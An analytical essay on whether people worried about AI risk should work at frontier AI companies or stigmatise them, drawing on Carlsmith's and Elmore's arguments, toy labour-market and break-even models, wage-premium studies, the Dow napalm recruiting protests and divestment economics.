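In its 2023 advice, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, 80,000 Hours described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "reasonably inclined towards safety". The charity rewrote the advice in 2024 because events since then had made it more concerned about such jobs, though it still thought that some people should take them. On a later page, *What should you do next?*, it tells people who already work at the companies that their influence "may disappear soon". The page's three examples all come from OpenAI. In one,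 current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained some commitments. The other two concern people who left. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, an influential forecast. For both, the job at OpenAI was useful partly as preparation for work elsewhere.

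### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith defended his November 2025 move to Anthropic while granting most of what critics say about the company. He sees a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic itself will play an important part. He doesn't think anyone has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The most promising plan he knows, which he spent much of a year writing up, is either to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem in a hurry, under commercial and political pressure. He writes that nobody in a wiser world would let these companies go ahead.

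He joined because he does not live in that world. He tentatively thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, because some useful things are hard to do from outside a frontier company and he considers Anthropic unusually likely to do them. He thinks these outweigh its part in speeding up the race. When he imagines the industry without Anthropic, he feels worse about it. This intuition is hard to check, because Anthropic's staff would be working elsewhere and might be doing more good there, or more harm.

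Carlsmith does not base his decision on it. He knows people doing valuable safety work at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to stay.

Carlsmith acknowledges an obvious weakness in his own work. He helps write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, yet most of the danger he fears comes from AI that disobeys its instructions. It is easy to tell a model not to take over the world, but hard to make it comply. He gives this objection some weight, but answers that an AI could also cause a catastrophe by following its instructions, as King Midas suffered from getting exactly what he asked for, and that there are many cases between clear obedience and open defiance. The document also matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to gain power, and he thinks he is especially well placed to work on it.

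Carlsmith also considers the view that people who fear AI should devote themselves to what he calls capability restraint, meaning efforts to slow or halt frontier development by enforceable agreement. Supporters of this view usually want to work from outside the companies, because the companies have strong reasons to resist. Carlsmith favours restraint but doesn't want everyone to work on it, since much of the point of a pause is to give safety research more time. He says a company can also promote restraint by setting an example in testing for danger, publishing alarming results and supporting regulation. An employee can help with the first two through ordinary research, but the third depends on what the company's leaders want. Carlsmith suspects he would push harder for regulation than Anthropic does, though he says he doesn't know the details of its lobbying.

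He acknowledges considerable drawbacks. If safety-minded people gather at one company, they may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise it, and a single failure there would affect too many of them at once. He accepts that he is making this worse. He also expects some limits on what he can say in public. Under the arrangement he negotiated, Anthropic approves what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He keeps the company's communications staff informed about his plans. He recognises that informal pressure, confidential information and lack of time could still silence him, and says that being unable to write as he wants would be a strong reason to leave.

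He also worries that his colleagues will change his mind for bad reasons, and that his shares will make him reluctant to press for anything that costs the company money. His precautions are to keep talking to people with other views, and to live so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares fall. But he won't promise to keep his present opinions, because his colleagues might be right. Finally, outsiders may take his working at Anthropic as a sign that the company is safe. He wrote the post partly to correct this impression, though he admits it isn't entirely false, since he feels more comfortable there than he would at some of its competitors.

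Most of these precautions depend on Carlsmith's own future judgement, which the job might distort. Apart from the condition about his writing, he sets no definite test for when he should leave. Nor does he set one for when Anthropic should drop out of the race, though he thinks it may one day have to do so on its own and wishes he were more confident that it would. One reader asked him what conditions would make that the right choice, and another asked whether investors wouldn't simply replace Dario Amodei with someone who would maximise profits.

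### Which way influence runs

Elmore replied "Sellout" on social media and called the post "grade A cope". Mordechai Rorvig, who later interviewed her for *The moral critic of the AI industry*, had felt some understanding for Carlsmith's anguished reasoning, but her condemnation made him ask whether he had been too forgiving.

She explained her reasons more fully to Shapira. She said Carlsmith had listed in detail what was wrong with the job and then taken it, as if the list excused him. She thinks he went because the work was exciting and nobody would punish him for it. She was angriest that people congratulated him. Effective altruists loved Carlsmith, and she believes his arrival reassured other Anthropic employees that they had been right to join.

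Elmore is right that admitting to a harm does not excuse it. But Carlsmith's defence is that the benefits outweigh the harm, so she needs to show that the benefits are smaller than he thinks. She had tried to do so in April 2025, arguing in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025) that one effective altruist cannot steer a company of a thousand people that has investors to satisfy and a race to win. In her view, the company influences the employee and not the other way round. In 2016 she had favoured placing safety-minded people at OpenAI, when it was small enough for them to shape its standards. She thinks that the success of ChatGPT ended that chance, and that the next two years showed OpenAI's safety teams were expendable.

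A participant called Jason took no position on whether anyone should work at the companies, but drew from her post the more general claims that people underestimate how much money and prestige affect their judgement, and overestimate how much they influence others compared with how much others influence them. Jason suspected that almost everybody believes they have more influence than they receive, which cannot be true of everybody.

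An advocate of joining can accept much of this, as a toy example shows. Suppose a worried engineer joins 999 colleagues who are not worried, and over a year everyone moves halfway towards the average opinion. She loses about half of her worry, while the company's average opinion has shifted by only a thousandth of the gap between her and them. Elmore would be right about the direction of influence. Yet a thousandth of the say over a company that may decide how the world gets superintelligence could be worth more than a large say almost anywhere else, although after a few such years the engineer may no longer want to use it.

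Jason suggested that she could protect herself by living far below her salary, keeping friends who have nothing to do with the company, and planning in advance how to check whether it has changed her. She could also say publicly what would make her reconsider and what would make her leave. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice about money and friends. The public commitment seems the most useful, because other people can hold her to it even if her views have drifted.

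Owen Cotton-Barratt thought Elmore's advice was overstated and probably harmful if people took it literally. Her claim that the work inevitably corrupts people did not match his impression of people at the companies. He was glad for employees to hear that they might be a villain's henchmen, since this could help them notice things they would otherwise miss, but he objected to her presenting it as the deep truth. Another participant, calebp, listed further benefits of working at the companies, including money to donate and a say in how companies use their systems, but acknowledged that these might not outweigh the costs.

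In the discussion, Elmore said the real harm is that effective altruists become less willing to speak out. Some have signed confidentiality agreements. Others hope a company will hire them, want to cooperate with its employees, or defer to friends who think well of Anthropic. She thinks they would achieve more by speaking out and adding to outside pressure for regulation. If abrahamrowe is right to worry that talk of future money from Anthropic is already changing the movement, the companies can affect people who never apply for a job.

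Cotton-Barratt granted that hopes of a job could keep people quiet. In his experience the problem is worse among people who want to work in AI policy, and he thought it showed only that some effective altruists should keep their distance from the companies. That is a good reply to the claim that nobody should join, but that advice is harder to follow in a community where the people who keep their distance may live with, or depend on grants from, people who don't. He also pointed out that a company job can give someone a better platform. Google DeepMind had recently published a paper on safety and security, which he thought would have influenced public debate much less if an unaffiliated group had written it.

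Their disagreement rests on different views of what could stop dangerous AI. Elmore thinks society must come to see developing ever larger models as morally wrong, because science will not make them safe in time. She is willing to lose some technical research to keep that moral message clear. Cotton-Barratt thinks the necessary agreement is practically out of reach without a big change, such as a near-consensus among scientists, public alarm at what AI does to everyday life, or better technology that helps everyone reason and coordinate. He expected company research to help with the first and probably the last. Elmore answered that countries have signed non-proliferation treaties before. Cotton-Barratt replied that a pause would be harder to agree and enforce than any of those treaties, because AI is also a hugely valuable economic technology.

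Jason asked her what would happen if effective altruists left the companies en masse. She expected almost nothing to change at the companies, but thought the movement would become clearer and less impotent. If she is right, resignations by safety staff would not slow AI directly, and any benefit would have to come from what the staff said and did afterwards.

Elmore has since told Shapira that some of Anthropic's decisions, such as saying something favourable about a pause, seem meant to appease employees who doubt that the company is righteous. This fits poorly with her claim that the influence runs only one way, because a company that has to make such gestures, even shallow ones, is responding to its staff. Shapira suggested that recruits should exploit this by banding together and setting terms before they join, such as the right to say publicly that somebody ought to stop the company.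 Elmore wished that people would do something like this, but she doubted that terms mean much to a company that has abandoned its own commitments.

### Safety research that improves products

Another participant wondered why the companies pay such high salaries to people who, according to Elmore, make no difference. Will Aldred suggested that they might make no difference to safety but help the company build products it can sell. This would be a serious problem for inside engagement, because an employee could resist every temptation and still do harm through the safety research itself.

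The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that if somebody at an AI company does safety research that can improve its products, the company will use it for that. It gives other examples besides reinforcement learning from human feedback. Scalable oversight aims to let people supervise AI on tasks too difficult for them to check unaided, and the essay describes it as relying on building AI that matches or surpasses human researchers. Tests for dangerous abilities also give developers a score to improve, and interpretability could show them how to make a network more efficient.

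Elmore also tells people outside the companies to give up technical safety research, since she expects the findings to be more useful for capabilities than for safety. This follows from the argument, because a company can read published work wherever it comes from. Moving a safety researcher from Anthropic to a university might delay the use of the researcher's results, but would not keep them out of the next model.

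80,000 Hours accepts the overlap but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance. It also thinks that training larger models on more data probably does most to hasten transformative AI, and that refining a finished model or building applications does less, although good products attract investment that pays for the next model. Neither side has measured these effects, which probably vary a lot between techniques. For example, every product team will be interested in a method that makes a model follow instructions, but a demonstration that the model deceives its trainers may interest regulators more.

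Faster AI development may also reduce risk in some cases. If progress on models slows while the world's stock of computer chips keeps growing, there could be far more computing power available when somebody later finds out how to build transformative AI. It might then develop faster and leave people less time to adapt. This is usually called a hardware overhang. OpenAI has similarly argued that society adapts better if AI arrives early and gradually. 80,000 Hours observes that Sam Altman's large computing ventures undermine that logic in OpenAI's case, since they add to the stock of hardware, but it does not think they refute the general argument. It adds that an unusually responsible company might reduce risk by moving quickly, if this kept less careful companies out of the field.

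### A break-even example

An invented example shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a safety researcher's work over her whole time at a company lowers the chance of a catastrophe by *r* = 0.001 percentage points (one in 100,000), and each month of delay in the arrival of transformative AI would lower it by *d* = 0.1 points. If her work also brings transformative AI forward by *t* months, her net contribution to safety is *r* − *dt*. She does harm on balance if *t* is greater than *r*/*d*, which is 0.01 months, or about 7.3 hours.

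That is very little time, although the benefit she has to set against it is not small. Across 8 billion people, a reduction of 0.001 points saves 80,000 lives on average. The threshold rises in proportion to the risk she removes and falls in proportion to the value of delay:

| Risk the researcher removes | If a month of delay is worth 0.01 points | If it is worth 0.1 points | If it is worth 1 point |
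|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 points | 7.3 hours | 44 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 0.001 points | 3 days | 7.3 hours | 44 minutes |
| 0.01 points | 1 month | 3 days | 7.3 hours |

Someone who believes in a hardware overhang may think that delaying AI development has no value, in which case no amount of acceleration would make her work harmful. If delay adds to the danger, the acceleration is a benefit of her work.

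The risk she removes depends partly on her employer. If the company has only a one in ten chance of acting on her findings, her expected benefit falls to 0.0001 points and the threshold to 44 minutes. The benefit of the job also depends on what she would otherwise do. If she could lower the risk by 0.0004 points at a government institute or a non-profit without speeding up AI, the company job would add only 0.0006 points, and would be the worse choice if it brought AI forward by more than about 4.4 hours.

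How much one person speeds up AI is the hardest quantity to estimate. An anonymous expert quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that one person's capabilities work does little harm. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so the expert reasoned that one more researcher would add about 1/6,000 to the field. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, the extra researcher would bring AI forward by about an hour and a half for each year of work, and would reach the threshold of 7.3 hours after five years.

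But a researcher at a frontier company probably contributes more than the average conference author. If she contributes ten times as much, she reaches the threshold in six months. If she is an average researcher and only a tenth of her work is useful for capabilities, it takes her fifty years. The author count is also old, and progress depends on computing power as well as people, so a particular applicant can't decide what to do from these figures. They show why two people who agree about the danger of AI and the value of delay can still give her opposite advice.

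The example also assumes that nobody else would do the work if she refused the job. If somebody else would, she adds less benefit and less acceleration by taking it, and the conclusion stays the same if both fall equally. But a replacement who cared less about safety might help the company's products just as much while reducing the risk less, which would make the case for taking the job stronger than the example suggests.

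## What happens when recruits stay away

When a worried engineer refuses a job at a frontier company, the company may leave the post empty, give it to the next-best applicant or raise the pay until someone suitable accepts. Which of these happens determines the value of her refusal, and of a stigma that leads thousands to refuse. A simple labour-market model shows what determines the outcome.

### Stigma as a pay cut

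Suppose shame makes a job feel as if it paid a fraction *t* less. If *t* is 10%, an engineer who earns $300,000 is only as willing to stay as she would be if she earned $270,000 at a company without the stigma. The result then depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, *a*, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, *b*, is the percentage by which companies cut their staff when pay rises by 1%.

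Shame drives some people away, and the companies raise pay to win them back or to attract others. If pay rises by a fraction *x*, the job feels as if its pay had changed by *x* − *t*, so the number of willing workers changes by *a*(*x* − *t*). The number of people the companies want to employ changes by −*bx*. Pay settles where these are equal, which gives:

- a rise in pay of *ta*/(*a* + *b*)
- a fall in employment of *tab*/(*a* + *b*)

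Both formulas are approximations that work best for small changes.

In an invented industry of 1,000 people with *t* = 10%, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, 200 people (20%) would leave at the old pay. The companies raise pay by about 6.7%, which refills 133 of those places and leaves them with 933 people, about 6.7% fewer than before. Research output probably falls by less, because it also depends on computing power and because a company short of staff will drop its least promising projects first. If output falls half as much as staff, it drops by about 3.3%, and the industry loses some 12 days of progress a year.

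A delay of twelve days a year is much smaller than the collapse of talent and money that Miller imagined, though the delays would add up if the stigma lasted. People who feel no shame also benefit, since they get the 6.7% pay rise and lose nothing.

### When somebody else takes the job

The model also gives an answer for a single person. If one engineer drops out whatever the pay, pay edges up, a few others come in, and the industry ends up short of *b*/(*a* + *b*) of a worker. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, her refusal removes a third of a worker. Replaceability is therefore a matter of degree, and other values give very different answers (*t* is 10% throughout):

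| Invented labour market | *a* | *b* | Change in staff | Change in pay | Progress lost a year | Workers lost per refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2 | 1 | −6.7% | +6.7% | 12 days | 0.33 |
| Companies hire at almost any price | 2 | 0.1 | −1.0% | +9.5% | 2 days | 0.05 |
| Many outsiders would join for slightly more pay | 10 | 1 | −9.1% | +9.1% | 17 days | 0.09 |
| Pay hardly affects who does the work | 0.2 | 1 | −1.7% | +1.7% | 3 days | 0.83 |

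Recruits who refuse a job are almost fully replaced when companies will pay whatever it takes. The same is true when many capable people would join for slightly better pay, yet stigma does the most damage in that market, because workers who join readily for more money also leave readily when the job feels worse. Where the work attracts the same few people at any salary, companies can't replace most of the people who refuse, but shame persuades few to do so. Campaigners therefore can't judge how well stigma will work in a market by how much one refusal matters there.

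80,000 Hours thinks the replaceability argument is not that strong. It takes the companies' high salaries and fast hiring as signs that they are short of talent, so an extra worker means extra work done. But high salaries are consistent with more than one row of the table. They could mean that capable people are scarce, in which case a refusal hurts the company, or that companies will pay almost anything, in which case a refusal mostly raises someone else's pay. 80,000 Hours also says that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor. It is hard to estimate, but the effect of one refusal in the table ranges from a twentieth of a worker to more than four-fifths, which is too wide a range to ignore.

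Raemon and 80,000 Hours both argue that a company picks the ablest applicants, so it loses output when one of them stays away, even if somebody else takes the job at once. If the replacement does 90% as much, the company loses a tenth of what its first choice would have done. 80,000 Hours also thinks that a person who believes the work is harmful has a strong common-sense reason not to do it, even if it would get done anyway.

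The elasticity *a* is much larger for a single company than for the whole industry, because an engineer can leave Anthropic for OpenAI without changing her profession. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 3, a company facing a stigma worth 10% of pay would lose about 23% of its staff, even after raising pay by nearly 8%. If most of them went to rivals, the industry would hardly slow down. If the stigma spread through effective altruism, and so mainly affected Anthropic, some of its staff could move to companies that the campaigners trust less.

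### How much more condemned employers pay

Adam Smith expected stigma to raise wages. In 1776 he wrote that opera singers earned so much because the public looked down on them, and that their pay would fall if opinion changed. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) tested this idea in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*. They asked people in Switzerland to rate how immoral various industries were, and compared the ratings with the hourly pay of tens of thousands of Swiss workers between 2010 and 2016. After they allowed for age, experience, managerial duties and other characteristics, pay was between 7% and 15% higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality, depending on which industries they included and whether students or a broader sample did the rating.

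Schneider and colleagues expected people to condemn industries including weapons, tobacco and lending. Lending may pay well for reasons unrelated to shame, and they acknowledge that industries can differ in ways their data don't capture.

The largest study looks at the opposite case, employers that people admire. For *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026) had 300 people rate how environmentally sustainable 95 sectors were, and matched the ratings to records of the entire Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. Their main results are for men, because they could use men's military aptitude scores to compare people of similar ability. Workers in the fifth of sectors rated most sustainable earned about 8% less than similar workers in the same occupation elsewhere. The gap was between 5% and 10% across different samples and methods.

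They tried to rule out other explanations. The pay gap was about 5% among people who had worked in both kinds of sector, and much the same among those who moved after a mass layoff, when workers were less likely to have chosen the timing. The gap did not close later through faster pay rises, and staff in green sectors did not work shorter hours. Companies also paid higher wages in years when bad news damaged their reputations, and an AI campaign would try to cause similar damage.

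In the model, employment falls by *b* times the percentage rise in pay, so a pay gap is a rough guide to lost staff. If an 8% gap came entirely from stigma and *b* were 1, the less admired employers would have about 8% fewer staff than they would without the stigma. But the Swedish gap may reflect a liking for green employers more than the dislike of dirty ones that a campaign of condemnation relies on.

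Executive pay is a more direct test, since the public associates executives with what their companies sell. Novak and Bilinski (2018), in *Social stigma and executive compensation*, studied the top managers of large and medium-sized American companies from 1992 to 2012. Those in tobacco, alcohol and gambling earned about $279,000 a year more than comparable executives elsewhere, in early-1980s dollars, or 24% of average pay. The premium was about $643,000 in tobacco and less than $200,000 each in alcohol and gambling. They also found that executive pay in the arms industry rose after the 2007 massacre at Virginia Tech, where a student killed 32 people.

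Executives seem to need the money because the stigma hurts their careers elsewhere. Chief executives in the three industries held 14% fewer seats on other companies' boards, and those in tobacco held 35% fewer. Executives who left these industries had 68% lower odds of finding another job within five years. An engineer who expected a job at an AI company to damage her later career would have a reason to stay away even if she felt no shame. But 80,000 Hours currently advises that such a job is among the best preparations for other work on AI risk.

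*The price of reputation* (Chen, Shen and Wang, 2023) gives the American finding some support. It also found higher total pay for managers in alcohol, gambling and tobacco, and a closer link between their pay and company performance. But the finding does not seem to hold everywhere. *Are there any negative career consequences for executives and directors* (Osiichuk, 2022) looked at listed companies in 21 EU countries and found no significant pay premium in these industries and no shortage of outside directorships. Osiichuk cites opinion polls in which Europeans show no overwhelming aversion to such companies. If the polls are right, *t* was close to zero for these executives, and the model would predict no premium. Most of these countries have some form of advertising ban, so formal disapproval evidently does not always make a job shameful.

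All these studies compare industries that still find staff. Tobacco companies have told shareholders and regulators that their image makes recruitment difficult, as Schneider and colleagues note, but the companies have kept recruiting by paying more. Frontier AI companies can afford to do the same as long as investors keep funding them.

### Who stays away

Stigma also changes who works in an industry, because it deters some kinds of people more than others. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 staff in the example are worried about catastrophic risk, and the net loss of 67 comes all from this group. The industry then has 133 worried people among 933 staff, so their share falls from 20% to about 14%.

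The industry's makeup could change much more than the net loss suggests. At the old pay 200 people left, and higher pay filled 133 of their places. If the 200 who left were all the worried employees and no newcomers were worried, none of the industry's 933 people would be worried. If shame affected everyone equally, the worried share would stay at 20%. An outsider who saw only the headcount could not tell these cases apart.

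The effect of people leaving depends heavily on what they were doing. In the earlier break-even example, a month of delay lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A safety researcher who worked at a non-profit instead of a company removed 0.0006 points less risk over her whole time there. With those values, a delay of 12 days a year lowers the risk by about 0.04 points each year. Moving 67 safety researchers out of the companies raises it by about 0.04 points in total, so the stigma seems to make up for their departure within a year.

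But if all 67 were safety researchers and only a tenth of their work was useful for capabilities, the delay would shrink to little more than a day a year, and the stigma would take ten years to make up for their loss. It would do so much faster if the 67 were engineers who build larger models. Campaigners who want delay therefore have good reason to exempt safety researchers from the stigma, if they can get people outside the companies to distinguish them from those engineers.

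Schneider and colleagues tested the selection effect in two experiments with students in Zurich. They first measured the students' scruples with a game in which a player could earn more by lying at other people's expense. The students then competed for jobs in small labour markets, where the others could see each student's photograph and whether that student had taken a job.

In an experiment with 240 students, the job was to advise a stranger choosing among ten options. Nine options earned the stranger money and paid for a child's malaria treatment. The tenth earned the stranger nothing and took a treatment away. Some students could get work only by recommending the tenth option and writing that it would save the most children, while others could get work giving honest advice. The less scrupulous students offered to do the dishonest job in 91% of their decisions, compared with 62% for the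 more scrupulous. More than a fifth of the more scrupulous students never offered to do it, even at the highest wage they could ask for. The dishonest job paid on average 2.58 francs more than the honest one, where the expected wage was 2.90 francs, and the gap grew over the rounds.

Refusal might have reduced the harm in that experiment, because some jobs could go unfilled. So Schneider and colleagues ran another one, with 354 students, in which exactly four jobs in each market got done no matter who refused. Workers had to choose a false statement about gun deaths to show to people in the United States, and move donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which lobbies against gun controls. Anyone who took the job could give up 0.20 francs to make the transfer smaller. Someone who cared only about results should have wanted the job, since refusing wouldn't prevent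 the harm and accepting let them reduce it cheaply.

The scrupulous students were still less willing to work, offering to do so in 79% of cases, against 97% for the less scrupulous. The less scrupulous were 21.5 percentage points more likely to get the job. Pay settled at almost twice what it would have been if all the workers had been purely selfish. The attraction of good work was weaker than the aversion to bad work. When the same kind of job moved money towards gun safety, scruples made no significant difference and nobody accepted lower pay for the chance to do good.

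A safety-minded person faces a similar choice when deciding whether to join an AI company that she thinks will carry on without her. The experiment suggests that if people came to see all work at such a company as immoral, many scrupulous people would refuse to join even where joining would reduce the harm. A campaign that calls the work shameful could not easily rely on the best of them to do it.

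The people who did take the immoral job behaved better than Schneider and colleagues had predicted. They paid to reduce the harm 17 percentage points more often than workers in the gun-safety job paid to increase the benefit. Higher wages seem to explain part of this, because better-paid workers were more willing to give up money. But it still mattered who got hired, because across both jobs scrupulous workers made the sacrifice 40% of the time and less scrupulous workers only 16%. It is uncertain how far this carries over to careers. The students gave up a few francs in a job that lasted an afternoon, whereas an engineer spends years with colleagues who can persuade her that the job is fine.

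### The campaign against Dow's recruiters

Dow Chemical won a government contract in 1965 to make napalm, the burning gel that American forces used in Vietnam. From 1966, American students demanded that Dow stop making it and that universities keep its recruiters away. Students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison blocked offices in February 1967 and protested again in October. According to the university, the October demonstration was the country's first university protest to turn violent, and Wisconsin Public Radio reports that the sit-in prevented most of the interviews Dow had planned there. That autumn, 250 Harvard students shut a Dow laboratory director in a conference room for seven hours.

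The campaign made Dow notorious but did not leave it short of applicants. That autumn, Time reported that the company was signing up graduates at about the same pace as the year before. Time later reported that Dow had interviewed 9,595 students between September and the following March, 900 more than in the previous season. College placement officers thought the publicity might have helped, since some students went to an interview to defy the demonstrators or to defend Dow's right to recruit. Koch, who studied chemical engineering at Wisconsin, recalled in *Out of protest, a profession* that he ended up at Dow, where he spent his whole career, only because of the protesters, who seemed to him to be trying to dictate his life choices.

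More interviews did not necessarily mean more hires, since some students may have turned up only to annoy the demonstrators and never taken a job. The number of American graduates was also growing each year, which could explain some of the rise. Even so, the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm (1967-1969)* records that Dow reported stable recruitment throughout the campaign. The protests may have kept some people away, but not enough to show in the totals.

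Dow's chief recruiter, Ramon Rolf, feared missing "the real bright, sensitive individual" who saw a mob and did not want to fight his way through it. The totals could not show this selection effect. Nobody seems to have measured whether Dow's new staff became less sensitive, but Koch's story suggests how it could happen. A protest that puts off one student can attract another who resents the protesters, so stigma could change the makeup of the workforce without shrinking it.

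Recruits in some fields may have faced less pressure than those in others. When Dow interviewed about 100 students at Harvard Business School, one of its recruiters told The Harvard Crimson that they had no trouble at all and that recruiting for business was quite different from recruiting scientists. AI companies also need salespeople, lawyers and accountants, and a stigma among computer scientists might not affect them.

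Dow could easily staff its napalm production, which employed about 100 of its 35,000 people and made up less than half of 1% of its sales. A chemist could join Dow and work on antifreeze or measles vaccine instead. Even if a campaign had driven away a tenth of Dow's recruits, Dow could still have fully staffed the napalm plant. Frontier AI companies are more vulnerable to a loss of recruits, because the models that campaigners object to are their main business and take up much of their best researchers' time.

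Dow's directors listened to the campaigners in May 1968 and renewed the napalm contract anyway. In June 1969 the company lost its bid to keep making napalm, and it is unclear whether the stigma contributed. When one company loses a bid, another normally wins it, so Dow's loss need not have reduced the supply of napalm. The same could happen in AI if stigma drove one company out of the field while its customers, chips and staff went to another.

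### Petroleum engineers and the price of oil

Enrolment in petroleum engineering at American universities fell steeply after the mid-2010s, while campaigners were trying to make fossil-fuel companies disreputable. This is weak evidence that stigma works, because the oil price had also fallen by more than half between the middle of 2014 and early 2015, and companies were laying off the kind of engineers these courses produce. Enrolment had also collapsed after oil prices fell in the 1980s, when few students chose a degree with climate change in mind.

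Pay can help to separate the two causes. Stigma reduces the supply of workers and so raises pay, whereas a lower oil price reduces demand for them and so lowers pay. With the same elasticities as before, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, if cheap oil makes companies want 20% fewer engineers at any given salary, employment falls by about 13% and pay by 6.7%. If a stigma worth 10% of pay arrives at the same time, employment falls by 20% and pay does not change. If an industry shed staff but pay did not fall, that would therefore be some evidence of stigma. The high salaries of petroleum engineers are little evidence by themselves, because these engineers were among the best-paid engineering graduates long before climate campaigners focused on them.

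The years after the oil price recovered offer better evidence for stigma. Oil was expensive again by 2022, but enrolment was slow to follow. Some students probably did not want to be part of the industry. Others may have been put off by its layoffs in two slumps within six years, or expected electric cars and climate policy to leave them without a job at fifty. A student who avoided oil because she expected it to decline would not avoid AI for the same reason if she expected it to grow.

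American oil production reached a record in 2023 despite the shortage of students. Enrolment affects only the flow of new workers, while output depends mainly on the people, equipment and techniques already in place. If recruits make up 10% of a workforce each year and stigma halves their number, the workforce is only 5% smaller after a year. Stigma would have to keep recruits away for several years to shrink the workforce substantially, unless it also persuaded existing staff to leave.

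### Scarce researchers and automated research

Frontier AI companies depend on a small number of people more than Dow did. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best researchers are extremely scarce, and that competition for them in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must now put safety first and accept regulation to keep them. Their scarcity gives researchers considerable influence over their employers, and in 2026 some used it to press OpenAI to support regulation.

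It is less clear that shame would move the most valuable staff. The model treats stigma as a fraction of pay, but the amount people would give up to avoid embarrassment at a dinner party may not rise with their salary. Someone who would give up $50,000 a year to avoid it would lose a quarter of a $200,000 salary, but only 0.5% of $10 million. The best-paid staff would then be the hardest to shame away. On the other hand, a researcher who is already rich can afford to act on her conscience, and the better-paid workers in the gun experiment were more willing to make a sacrifice. A campaign might achieve more by persuading a few dozen such researchers than by deterring thousands of students, provided the researchers left the industry rather than moving to a rival.

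The companies also report that AI does a growing share of their research. They have commercial reasons to say so, but if they are even roughly right, the values in the model will change. Companies that can use AI in place of people will cut more jobs when pay rises, so *b* will go up, and each departure will slow research less. Suppose *b* doubles to 2 and a 10% loss of staff reduces output by 1% instead of 5%. The same stigma would then remove 10% of the staff instead of 6.7%, but delay progress by less than four days a year instead of 12. Campaigners might take the extra departures as a sign of success, even though the industry would need those people less.

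Automation could give some researchers more leverage for a while. If AI does four-fifths of the tasks in a project but cannot go on until a researcher has chosen a direction or checked a result, losing that researcher can stop the whole project. This leverage would last until AI could make those decisions too. Nobody knows how long that will take, and it may differ between companies.

The selection effect would matter more in either case. Among 1,000 researchers, one indifferent person may do little damage. If 50 people supervise AI systems that do most of the research, each is responsible for a much larger part of what the company builds, and fewer colleagues are there to notice a mistake or object to a risky decision. A stigma that removed ten worried people from a group of 50 could greatly change the group's judgement while hardly slowing its work.

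Discouraging students would be the slowest way to delay AI development. A first-year undergraduate whom a campaign deters today would not have joined a frontier company for several years, and by then AI may be doing much of the work that junior researchers do now. Campaigners who expect powerful AI soon have to reach current employees, whose salaries, shares and friends at the company give them reasons to stay despite the shame.

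## What happens when investors stay away

Miller expected stigma to drive away investors as well as staff, and frontier AI companies need a great deal of money for chips and data centres. Economists have studied divestment, which means selling or refusing to buy a condemned industry's shares or debt. They have also compared it with engagement, in which investors keep their shares and press the company to change. Investing is therefore the best-studied parallel to the choice between condemning AI companies and working inside them.

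### From a sale to a cancelled project

When an investor sells a share, the company that issued it loses no money. The company got its money when it first sold the share, and later sales only change who owns it, so divestment has to work indirectly.

Suppose a share costs $50 and investors expect it to pay $5 a year for as long as the company lasts, a return of 10%. Some of them come to think the company is immoral and sell. The remaining investors must hold more of the stock, which ties more of their savings to one company, so they will buy only at a lower price. If the price falls to $48, a buyer earns 10.4%, which becomes the company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer anyone who gives it new money. To raise $1 billion, it must now sell 20.8 million shares instead of 20 million. A project that would earn 10.2% is no longer worth funding, so the company grows more slowly.

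The weak point in this chain is the fall in price, because investors who don't share the moral objection will see $48 as a bargain and buy until the price is almost back to $50. How close the price gets depends on how many of these investors there are and how easily they can swap other shares for this one.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, reduced this to a formula. When some investors refuse to hold "dirty" stocks, the cost of capital of dirty companies rises, relative to that of clean ones, by approximately

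*P* × *V* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

*P* is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, historically about 6% a year. *V* is the dirty companies' share of the stock market. *γ* is the fraction of all invested money that belongs to investors who refuse to hold dirty stocks, so *γ*/(1 − *γ*) is the ratio of their money to everyone else's. *ρ* is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean stocks. If *ρ* is close to 1, the two rise and fall together, so investors need almost no discount to hold dirty stocks in place of clean ones.

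Berk and van Binsbergen classed US stocks as dirty if a large ethical index left them out. These stocks made up 27% of the market. The correlation was 0.93, and ethical funds held about 2% of the money in mutual funds. The formula then gives 6% × 0.27 × 0.0204 × 0.135, or about 0.0044%, which is 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If the whole difference falls on the dirty company, the $50 share loses two cents.

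| Money that refuses | Dirty share of the market | Correlation | Rise in cost of capital | Price of the $50 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 basis points | $49.98 |
| 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.79 basis points | $49.96 |
| 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 11 basis points | $49.47 |
| 80% | 27% | 0.93 | 88 basis points | about $46 |

The second row uses a narrower definition of dirty stocks, and the third uses the highest estimate of ethical money that Berk and van Binsbergen found, which came from the ethical investment industry itself. The last row is rough because the formula is less accurate when most investors refuse. Berk and van Binsbergen think ethical investors would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

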